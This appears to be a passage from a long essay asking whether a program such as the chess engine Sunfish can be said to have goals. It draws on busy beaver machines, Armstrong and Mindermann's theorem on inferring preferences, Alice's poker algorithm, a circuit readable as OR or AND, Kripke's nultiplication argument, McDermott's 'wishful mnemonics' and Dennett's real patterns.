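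The six-state value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* put the number of undecided machines at 608 on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The number had been 797 a month earlier, and the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to the use of AI. The longest-running six-state machine that researchers have proved to stop takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. In this notation, 10↑↑3 is a tower of three tens, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound on the machine's running time is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third, so nobody will ever see the machine stop. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

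Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, is opaque in a different way. The title of its page on the collaboration's website, bbchallenge's *1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA*, is the whole program. Researchers understand how it works very well, and have reduced its behaviour to simple arithmetic. The calculation starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down each time: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A tally starts at zero, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd number, so it stands at 10 after these eight numbers. Antihydra stops if the tally ever falls below zero.

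If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the tally rises by half a point per number on average, so it will almost certainly never fall that far. BusyBeaverWiki calls such machines "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". But nobody has proved that the sequence doesn't contain an enormous run of odd numbers. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Reading Antihydra's table more carefully would probably not help, since the two-line version has the same difficulty.

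Larger machines can encode famous problems directly. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, is false. Nobody knew then whether it would stop. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, which shows that the machine will run forever. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day that nobody yet understood the proof's many steps, and quoted the mathematician Maksym Radziwill's complaint that it doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

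For some machines, proving that they never stop may require stronger assumptions than mathematicians usually make. Imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds one. A proof in ZFC that this program never stops would also prove that ZFC is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The September bulletin reports a Twitter user's claim to have found, with GPT-6 Astra, a 256-state machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle, though a formal check was still in progress. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) relays news of a 192-state machine that stops only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. But ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent, so anyone who accepts the standard axioms can conclude that this machine runs forever.

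### Predicting the result without the moves

With a strong chess player, the situation is almost reversed, because an observer can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same whichever of them was about to play. He can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city may have no idea which way a friend will turn at each junction on the way to the airport, yet be confident that they will get there.

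Yudkowsky's explanation is that he knows where Kasparov is trying to steer the game and believes Kasparov is good enough to get it there. Both parts are necessary. A version of *Sunfish* that looked only one half-move ahead could have the same evaluation function as the ordinary version, and could be described as having the same goal, but it would lose to any decent player. The Goldbach program shows another limit of the approach. Its goal is obvious, but even the most skilled search can succeed only if an exception exists.

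Yudkowsky didn't have Kasparov's code, but someone with the code of *Sunfish* can run it under fixed conditions to find its exact move in any position. A description of the program's goal can still be useful to that person. Running the program gives only one move at a time, and predicting the result of a game also requires the opponent's moves, which can't be found by running code if the opponent is a human beginner.

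Trying everything the beginner might do would take too long. With about 31 legal moves per position, the beginner could play the first ten moves in about 820 trillion ways. *Sunfish* took 0.9 seconds over the first move of its sample game, and at that speed it would need more than 20 million years to answer them all, with most of the games still unfinished. But we can predict the result immediately from the goal description. *Sunfish* is trying to win and is much better than a beginner, so it will probably win whatever the beginner plays. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 2000 should score about 95 per cent of the points against a player rated 1500.

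Someone with unlimited time would learn nothing from the goal description that they couldn't work out from the code and a complete list of possible games. The description lets people reach some of the same conclusions with less work, but with less detail and certainty. It doesn't specify the next move, and nobody could have used it to predict the rook move that Deep Blue's bug produced.

But the time it takes to work out what a program will do also affects what people know. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing criticised the assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He thought this assumption lay behind the view that machines can never surprise anyone. A reader of *Sunfish* has the facts that determine the result of every game against every possible opponent, but doesn't know those results. If the reader expects a win because of the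 goal description, and good evidence supports that description, they have learned something they could not have worked out from the code in a lifetime. Much of that evidence comes from outside the code, such as the program's rating and past games.

Not every program can be predicted this easily. In the same paper, Turing describes a small program that he had set up on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Trying every number would take about 630 million years at two seconds each. Anyone who had the code, however, could work out the next reply by following the instructions. Saying that the program had a goal would not help predict the reply unless one could also say which numbers it was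 trying to produce.

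## Can one fully known program be read as having different goals?

Yudkowsky predicted that Kasparov would win because he assumed that Kasparov wanted to win and was good at it. Other pairs of assumptions give the same prediction. Someone who believed that Kasparov was trying to lose, but was very bad at it, would also expect him to win. This reading is absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to say what rules it out if the only evidence is how he plays.

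### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this problem as a theorem. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer system infers what people want from what they do. Such systems usually assume that people act sensibly apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a system that doesn't account for these mistakes will treat them as preferences. The system therefore has to infer a person's goals and failings at the same time. Although the paper is about people, the theorem applies to anything that has a policy, including a chess program.

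A *reward function* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, with higher numbers for better actions. A *planner* is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that comes between wanting something and acting, including skill, bias and carelessness. If planner p returns policy π when given reward function R, written p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of π.

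The two readers of *Sunfish* in effect divided the program into a reward and a planner in different ways. Suppose the program wastes a pawn because of the horizon effect. The first reader combines a reward for winning with a planner that looks only a few moves ahead. The second combines a reward for high scores at that depth with a planner that makes no mistakes. Both combinations produce the wasted pawn.

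According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that turns R into π. To prove this, let p ignore R and always return π, so that p(R) = π for every R. (The theorem also states that if a planner can return π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.) Someone who knows only a system's complete policy therefore can't rule out any goal.

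More observation would not resolve this ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Two better-known ambiguities are less troublesome. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best, but this is harmless because the system's preferences stay the same too. A perfectly rational agent in a single environment might have any of several goals, but an observer can narrow them down by watching it in enough other environments. This doesn't work when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

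A car's windscreen wiper with a rain sensor is simple enough to work through completely. The glass is either wet or dry, and the wiper either wipes or rests. Its policy is to wipe when the glass is wet and rest when it is dry. All five readings in this table produce that policy:

| Reading | Wet, wipe | Wet, rest | Dry, wipe | Dry, rest | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Picks the higher number |
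| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the numbers and follows a fixed rule |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher number |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower number |
| Ordinary, reversed | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 | Picks the lower number |

In the ordinary reading, clear glass scores 1 and wiping subtracts 0.1 for wear. On wet glass, wiping scores 0.9 and resting scores 0, so the wiper wipes. On dry glass, wiping still scores 0.9, but resting scores 1, so it rests.

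Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three readings degenerate. The indifferent planner has no goal and follows a built-in rule, "wipe when wet, rest when dry." The greedy planner is perfectly rational, but its only goal is to do whatever the wiper does. The anti-greedy reading reverses both the goal and the rationality, so the wiper's goal is to avoid doing what it does, and it always picks the action that serves that goal worst. In the last row, the wiper's goal is to have dirty glass and worn blades, and it fails completely to achieve either.

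The choice of reading matters to someone who wants to build a replacement that serves the wiper's goal better, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the wiper will do. Under the ordinary and greedy readings, the machine needs no changes. If it is indifferent, any replacement will do. Under the readings in the last two rows, the ideal replacement would stay still in the rain and wipe when the glass is dry.

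There is also no cautious way to help without choosing a reading. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between the best available outcome and the actual one. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. If no reward function can be ruled out, the helper can't rule out that much regret.

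### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that silly readings like those of the wiper are always among the simplest, so this preference does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

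Suppose the shortest decomposition of a policy into a planner and a reward function takes 10,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, and the instruction to do this might take another 20 bits, so the policy needs at most 10,020 bits. The indifferent reading adds to the policy an instruction to ignore the reward function and a reward function that is always zero. If these additions take 50 bits, the indifferent reading needs at most 10,070 bits, only 70 more than the shortest decomposition. The greedy and anti-greedy readings also require only short additions to the policy.

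Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Giving −p the reward function −R therefore has the same result as giving p the reward function −(−R), which is R. So any sensible account of what someone wants has an opposite that fits the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the description.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent reading, which takes no extra time. The greedy reading looks slow because in chess it would have to run the whole program about 31 times per turn, once for each legal move, to check whether the program would play that move. But the greedy planner can include a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward function and runs the program once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner,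 or only the reward function, fails because each degenerate reading puts almost all its complexity into one of them. Requiring both to be about equally complex also fails, because a reading can combine the two, using the indifferent reading in half of all situations and the greedy reading in the rest.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which their favourite reading is written as a single 0 and every other reading is enormously long. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to apply a planner, reverse a sign or find the largest of several numbers. Ordinary languages such as Python qualify. It is an open problem to define a reasonable language in general, but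 anyone who chose a language because it gave the right reading would already have to know which reading was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate readings are close to the shortest possible. Their claim that the sensible reading is not close to the shortest is weaker, because they argue for it only informally, by pointing out how much detail an account of human irrationality needs. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

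This shows that a sensible account of a person is long. But a complete description of what a person would do in every situation is long too, and perhaps the shortest way to write it is in terms of what the person wants and how they fall short in pursuing it. The argument might also prove too much. One can construct a silly theory of physics in which the universe starts empty and a single law lists everything that happens afterwards, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

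The objection seems strongest for hand-written programs. Nobody could list what *Sunfish* does in every position, and the shortest description may well look something like its 131 lines, with a search and a set of scoring tables. A preference for simplicity might then rank the degenerate readings slightly below a natural one. But it would hardly penalise the reversed reading, and it wouldn't decide between the two people who read *Sunfish*, because their readings need mostly the same code. The first puts the tables in the planner, as a way of estimating who will win, and the second puts them in the reward function.

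### Alice's poker algorithm

One objection to applying this to *Sunfish* is that the theorem starts from a policy, whereas we have the code. Two programs with the same policy can work in completely different ways, as *Sunfish* and the imaginary book of its moves do, and the difference might reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that looking inside a program can help, and give an example from poker.

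Alice holds two kings. The five shared cards are a third king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and then the hand ends. If she calls, she may want to win the money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and believe from his confidence that he has the two tens.

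In the follow-up to *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong writes Alice's decision as a short algorithm. In Python it would look roughly like this:

```
p_win = a * h1(alice_cards, board) + (1 - a) * h2(bob_behaviour)
if p_win > 0.5:
    action = "call"
else:
    action = "fold"
```

The first heuristic, h1, estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, on the assumption that Bob's hand is random. The second, h2, estimates it from how Bob behaves. The number a determines how much weight each gets. Here h1 is about 0.999. If Bob's confidence makes h2 equal to 0.1, four versions of the algorithm behave as follows:

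| Test | a | p_win | Action | Apparent goal and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_win > 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Call | Wants to win, expects to win |
| p_win > 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Fold | Wants to win, expects to lose |
| p_win < 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Fold | Wants to lose, expects to win |
| p_win < 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Call | Wants to lose, expects to lose |

The first and last versions both call, for opposite reasons, and the middle two both fold. Someone who sees only what Alice did in this hand can't tell the versions in either pair apart, but someone with the code can, by checking a and the direction of the inequality.

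That reading, however, depends on the names, and the program would run the same way if `p_win` were called `x`. The code establishes only that h2 returns a lower number when Bob seems more confident. If Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, his confidence suggests a weak hand, so a low number means that she is likely to win. The second version would then be folding in order to lose. The same line of code can therefore be read as having the opposite goal if a reader changes their mind about what one number represents.

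Armstrong thinks the ambiguity shrinks as a program becomes more detailed and better connected to the world, until only a few interpretations make sense. Suppose h2 learned from experience to move in the right direction whenever Bob turned over his cards, or suppose it also took Alice's cards into account and rose when they were better. It would then be much harder to argue that h2 was anything but an estimate of her chance of winning.

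Armstrong tests this with a harder case from *Codenames*, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a card. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin". Alice's algorithm picks the word that her model of Bob's associations puts closest to the clue, and the model is so bad that she picks "New York". The model also gets less accurate each time she learns something new. She could be described as trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or as trying to lose with an accurate model whose sign is reversed. Armstrong thinks the first description could be right if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she thinks about Bob, and that otherwise works. The evidence then comes from how the rest of the program uses the faulty part, so a reader could not settle the question by studying that part alone.

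### The sign of a score

The direction of the inequality in Alice's algorithm also doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose, unless the reader knows which of those two probabilities is being tested. If a programmer replaced her chance of winning with her chance of losing and changed the test from "greater than 0.5" to "less than 0.5", every decision would stay the same.

The same is true of any program that looks for the highest score. In the earlier minimax example, moves A, B and C had values of +0.2, −3.0 and −1.0, and the program played A because its value was the highest. If a programmer reversed the signs, to −0.2, +3.0 and +1.0, and had the program play the move with the lowest value, it would still play A. The two versions do the same calculation and choose the same moves, although one maximises a score and the other minimises a penalty.

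This change doesn't affect the goal if the goal is an outcome on the board. Both versions steer towards checkmating the opponent, whether the code represents that with 30,000 or −30,000, so anyone who thinks *Sunfish* is trying to win can say so about either version.

The more radical, reversed reading in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is that *Sunfish* hates checkmating its opponent and has a planner that reliably picks whatever it hates. No line of code contradicts this, because the code doesn't state that the program likes what it maximises. Changing the program doesn't rule out the reading either. If *Sunfish* had more time to search, it would win more often, but on the reversed reading this would mean that its planner was even more perverse.

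We can rule this reading out by assuming that a system is not trying to avoid what it reliably brings about. Dennett's intentional stance includes an assumption of this kind, since the person using it expects the machine to act sensibly on its goals. The assumption is very weak, and hardly anyone would reject it, but it is about what counts as having a goal, and nobody could discover it by reading *Sunfish*'s code.

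### What a reader still has to add

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help identify a person's preferences. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a way to infer the preferences from the model. Armstrong promised a post on the issue, which was presumably *Learning human preferences*.

That post distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. Black-box knowledge covers its policy. White-box knowledge covers its algorithm, like having the source code with every name replaced by a random string. "Structured white-box" knowledge adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Armstrong thinks that a preference for simplicity helps greatly in getting from the policy to the algorithm, but not from the algorithm to the labels. The simplest labelling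 may be the indifferent reading again, with "action selector" applied to nearly the whole program and beliefs and preferences reduced to connections that pass information along.

A chess player could probably restore most of the missing names in *Sunfish*. One part of the program's memory changes with every move just as a chessboard does, and one of the values belongs to a piece that moves in an L shape. This supports Armstrong's claim that a rich program has few sensible interpretations.

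But it doesn't settle the argument about *Sunfish*. One of Armstrong's examples of an ambiguous labelling swaps "beliefs" and "preferences" while leaving the structure unchanged, and the two readers do nearly the same with the scoring tables. The first reader takes the tables to contain beliefs about who is likely to win, while the second takes them to contain preferences among positions. Armstrong suggests also assuming that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. The tables never change, so under that assumption they contain preferences, but they could just as well contain beliefs that the program can't revise. Armstrong's test for h2 was whether it learns from results, and that test can't be applied to *Sunfish* because it doesn't learn.

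In the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions", and in the later post Armstrong calls them "structural assumptions". For people, he suggests assuming, for example, that regret reveals a gap between what someone expected and what happened, that people tell the truth about their values in certain circumstances, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He thinks any judgement people make about each other's preferences could be used this way, as long as someone adds it explicitly.

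In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already share many of these assumptions. For example, they mostly agree about who is angry, and that being drunk makes people less rational. Alice could long for Bob and still behave exactly like someone who cared only about money, but then she would not be recognisably human. This optimism applies only partly to chess programs. People readily agree about what would count as a chess player trying to lose, but they have no shared way of deciding whether a scoring table is a belief.

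A commenter on that post objected that the assumptions people make about each other are no easier to extract than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was insoluble. The commenter also noted that when one person imagines another, the imagined person's preferences are in the first person's head too, so an investigator has to tell the two sets apart. Minimax has a simple version of this problem, because half of its steps choose the lowest score available. These steps are most naturally read as the opponent's choices and the others as the program's own, and the rules about whose turn it is strongly support this reading.

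A more basic objection, raised in the comments on *Learning human preferences*, is that perhaps no part of a program corresponds to its preferences, and "preferences" are just something onlookers calculate from the parts. Someone replied that preferences are indeed a way of interpreting a robot, but might still be a natural one. Another commenter gave the example of hockey teams switching ends after the first period. Separating what a team wants from how it plays makes the change much easier to describe. The same is true when *Sunfish* plays Black instead of White. Almost every move is different, but "it is trying to checkmate the other side" covers both cases. The reward for repeating the program's own moves, by contrast, would need a separate entry for each position.

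### One circuit, two functions

Philosophers of computation have found a similar ambiguity in devices far simpler than a chess program. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe a component with two inputs and one output. It puts out 7–10 volts if exactly one input is at 7–10 volts, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts in every other case. If "low" means 0–3 volts and "high" means 4–10 volts, it works like this:

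| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 | With high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | High | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Low | High | High | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The component computes OR if high voltage stands for 1 and AND if it stands for 0, though its physical behavior is the same in both cases. Under the first reading, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Under the second, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

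Swapping the labels 0 and 1 has the same effect as reversing the score. OR returns the larger of its two inputs and AND returns the smaller, so a swap that turns OR into AND turns a maximum into a minimum. A device that adds can also be used to multiply if each number x stands for 2 to the power of x, since 2 + 3 = 5 then represents 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules rely on the same relationship.

Swapping labels makes only some interpretations possible. For example, it can't turn OR into exclusive OR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. To get exclusive OR from this component, one has to move the line between high and low so that only 7–10 volts counts as high. Papayannopoulos and colleagues treat these as separate ambiguities, one about how to group the physical states and one about what the groups represent. The component example doesn't depend on Putnam and Searle's much more extreme claim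 that every physical system computes everything.

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, connects such a component to a robot arm with pressure sensors on its left and right sides. In one arrangement, high voltage represents pressure and the arm moves when there is pressure on either side. In another, low voltage represents pressure and the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. Shagrir argues that OR explains the first arm's behavior and AND explains the second's, although the component is the same. What the component computes must therefore depend partly on something outside it, which he proposes is what the voltages represent.

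The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she accepts that the component can be interpreted either way, but argues that nothing is indeterminate once someone has specified how it responds to each voltage. On her view, the wiring between the sensors and the component is outside the component but is a matter of cause and effect, and what the voltages represent adds nothing to the explanation. Curtis-Trudel takes an intermediate position, on which a device has exactly one computational identity relative to a fixed scheme of labels. All three could agree on how both arms will move, but they differ over whether "it computes OR" describes the component alone or the component under an interpretation.

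This argument is weaker for a program whose source code is available. The definition of Python fixes what "or" means, and anyone who builds a computer to run Python has to choose voltages that implement that definition. Swapping the labels for high and low voltage throughout a laptop running *Sunfish* would change the descriptions of its circuits but not the moves on the screen.

However, labels can affect a goal when two tasks have the same structure. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, the winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. The game therefore has the same structure as tic-tac-toe, and one program could play both perfectly. If its code had random names, nobody could tell whether it was trying to complete a line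 or to reach 15. Connecting it to a screen that displayed noughts and crosses would presumably settle the matter for most people, much as the sensors do for Shagrir's arm. This is a minor worry for *Sunfish*, since nobody uses its moves for anything but chess.

### Kripke's machine from the sky

Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt, about whether the physical facts determine which program a machine is running. His argument appears in a long footnote in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He described the book's main argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), but he spoke for himself in lectures on machines in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from the footnote and the transcript of one lecture. The argument targets functionalism, one version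 of which holds that mental states are like the states of a running program, whatever hardware runs it.

A calculator that people use for multiplying can't give the product of every pair of numbers, so that can't be the reason to say it multiplies. Its memory is too limited for large enough numbers, and it will also make occasional errors and one day break down. Burgess defines another function, "nultiplication", which gives the product when the inputs are smaller than some number N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Every answer the calculator will ever give fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

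Kripke's main point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program it is supposed to be running. One therefore can't identify the calculator's program by saying that it would always give the product if it had enough memory and never malfunctioned, because one needs to know the program to identify a malfunction. For inputs above N, an ideal version of the calculator would give the product if it is seen as a multiplier and zero if it is seen as a nultiplier.

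People rarely notice this because they usually know what a machine's designers intended. We would lack this information about a machine that "just fell from the sky", in Kripke's phrase. Burgess adds that we also lack it about the brain, unless a god designed the brain and has told us what it was for.

Whether Deep Blue's rook move in the first game of the 1997 match was a malfunction depends on the standard used to judge it. The move was a malfunction judged by what the team wanted, but correct judged by the program the machine was running, which included a bug. In their accounts, the builders treat the move as a fault because they use the first standard. Reading every instruction in the program would not show that this standard was the right one.

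Kripke's doubt is easier to limit for someone who has the source code of *Sunfish*. A program for nultiplication needs an extra line to check for large numbers, and a program that tries to win only games shorter than N moves would need a similar line. *Sunfish* has no such line. The code thus provides a standard by which a broken circuit counts as a malfunction. But it does so only because people agree that the laptop is supposed to be running that code, with Python's ordinary meaning, and Kripke asks what in the laptop makes this so.

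One reply is that multiplication is the simplest function that fits the answers. According to Burgess, Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would also need interpretation. A similar difficulty about programming languages arises in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis reply that some distinctions are more natural than others, independently of human interests, and that multiplication, unlike nultiplication, follows a natural one. Burgess says he can answer this only with an "incredulous stare", so he offers little argument against it.

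*Miscomputing Individualistically* defends another option, on which a machine's physical structure and the laws of nature determine what it computes, regardless of its designers or surroundings. According to the paper, this view makes it easy to explain what it means for a machine to compute incorrectly. The view is a minority position, and it denies what Kripke was trying to show.

Kripke's argument may also be so general that it raises no special problem for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's observation that such sceptical arguments apply to anything that is supposed to have content, mental or not. In the book, Kripke asks what makes it true that a person means multiplication by "multiplication", since the person has also done only finitely many calculations and sometimes gets them wrong. Kasparov,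 too, played only finitely many games and made mistakes in some of them. If that leaves it open whether Deep Blue was playing chess or a game that differs from chess only after a trillion moves, it leaves the same question open about Kasparov.

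## Is a goal something written inside a machine or a pattern in what it does?

Most people who disagree about *Sunfish* accept that it is playing chess, but they differ on what would make it true that the program is trying to win. On a structural view, a goal is part of a machine's mechanism, so one has to look inside to find it, while on a behavioural view it is a pattern in what the machine does, whatever mechanism produces it. If the behavioural view is right, reading the source code is only one way of finding out what the program would do.

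### What is left when the names are gone

A programmer can call any part of a program GOAL. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this kind of naming in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he wrote, is "merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase Melanie Mitchell has since used in a list of fallacies about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

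In one of McDermott's examples, a program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge. Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* suggests renaming every symbol. Nobody could then tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, because the English names had supplied all the meaning.

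McDermott's test is easy to apply to a chess program. Suppose one line sets a variable called GOAL to the word "checkmate" and no other line uses it. Once the variable is renamed G0034, there is no reason to call it a goal, and deleting it would not change any moves. Now suppose G0034 is instead the large number that the search assigns to checkmate. Setting it to zero would make the program treat checkmate like a draw and pass up forced wins. There is much better reason to call this number a goal, whatever its name. The test doesn't show whether that reason is the number's role inside the program or its effect on the moves.

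### A stored goal and a thermostat

Some programs have a special place for goals. In belief-desire-intention programming, named after a theory of human action, the programmer lists what the program takes to be true, what it should achieve, and plans for achieving it. In Jason, a system for writing such programs, a very simple heating controller might look like this:

```
cold(house).
!warm(house).
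+!warm(house) : cold(house) <- switch_on(heater).
```

The first line is a belief and the second, with its exclamation mark, is a goal. The third is a plan to switch on the heater when the goal is a warm house and the belief is that the house is cold. If someone replaces "warm" with "G0034" throughout, Jason still handles the second line as a goal by looking for a plan that matches it, so the program partly passes McDermott's test.

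However, once the heater is on, the plan is complete, and Jason drops the goal without checking the temperature. If the heater then fails, the house stays cold and the program does nothing. A careful programmer would add a check, but the example shows that a program can store a goal explicitly and still be very bad at pursuing it.

A simple thermostat has the opposite combination. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in *The Road to Wanting*, from the online supplement to their book, made of two strips of different metals welded together so that they bend as the temperature changes. The bending strip switches on the heater at 70°F and the air conditioner at 74°F. Nothing in the thermostat represents the temperature as a number, let alone a desired temperature, yet it keeps the house between 70 and 74 degrees in a fairly wide range of weather.

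Yudkowsky and Soares count what a thermostat does as a very simple version of wanting. They also note that it doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, search for actions with particular consequences, or learn from results. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

### The queen that came out early

Chess programs can also have tendencies that don't correspond to any line of their code. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known example in an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer had criticised a rival's program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", a remark people often retell as being about what the program wants. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett reports that nothing at any level of the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

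A simple scoring rule could have this effect. Suppose a program gets a point for every square to which one of its pieces can move. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four possible moves. If White moves it to h5, it has thirteen. Bringing out the king's knight gives the knight only two more moves and blocks most of the queen's. A program that looked one move ahead would therefore bring out its queen, although its programmer may never have thought about when queens should move.

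The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) with the slogan "No intentional causation without explicit representation". He accepted that Dennett's program might contain no rule about the queen. A program has to represent the things it computes with, such as positions on the board, but it has to represent a rule only if consulting that rule is one of its steps. On Fodor's account, the thought "better get the queen out" never occurred in that machine, and the remark described the usual result of its other operations.

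Someone with the source code could confirm that the program never consults such a rule. Dennett and Fodor agreed on this but disagreed about whether the habit showed what the program thought. Dennett expected that many human beliefs likewise correspond to no particular item in the brain.

### Goals as patterns

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that talk of goals helps people predict a chess computer. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that the patterns such talk describes are real. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

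One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. If someone changes the colour of nine dots at random, the pattern is imperfect but still real, and one can describe the picture by giving the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so this description might take 150 bits in all.

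The claim "*Sunfish* is trying to win" works in a similar way. Recording which of 31 legal moves a program played takes about five bits. If a good player can usually narrow the choice to five moves by assuming that the program is trying to win, recording which of those it played takes only about 2.3 bits. Exceptions, such as wasted pawns and other blunders, take extra bits.

Dennett accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit the same creature, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. Both readers of *Sunfish* could then be right. The claim that the program is trying to win is short but has exceptions, such as moves caused by the horizon effect. The claim that it is trying to get the best score at a certain depth has almost no exceptions but takes much longer to state, because it has to include the scoring tables.

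Philosophers have had a similar argument about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) imagines Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. The entry also gives two standard objections to defining belief by behaviour. The first is that a belief has no characteristic behaviour, since someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The second is that some beliefs never show in behaviour, like those of a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong and kept quiet.

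Both objections apply to goals. Alice's call in the poker example was consistent with two opposite goals because it also depended on what she believed. A program waiting for its opponent to move shows no sign of a goal.

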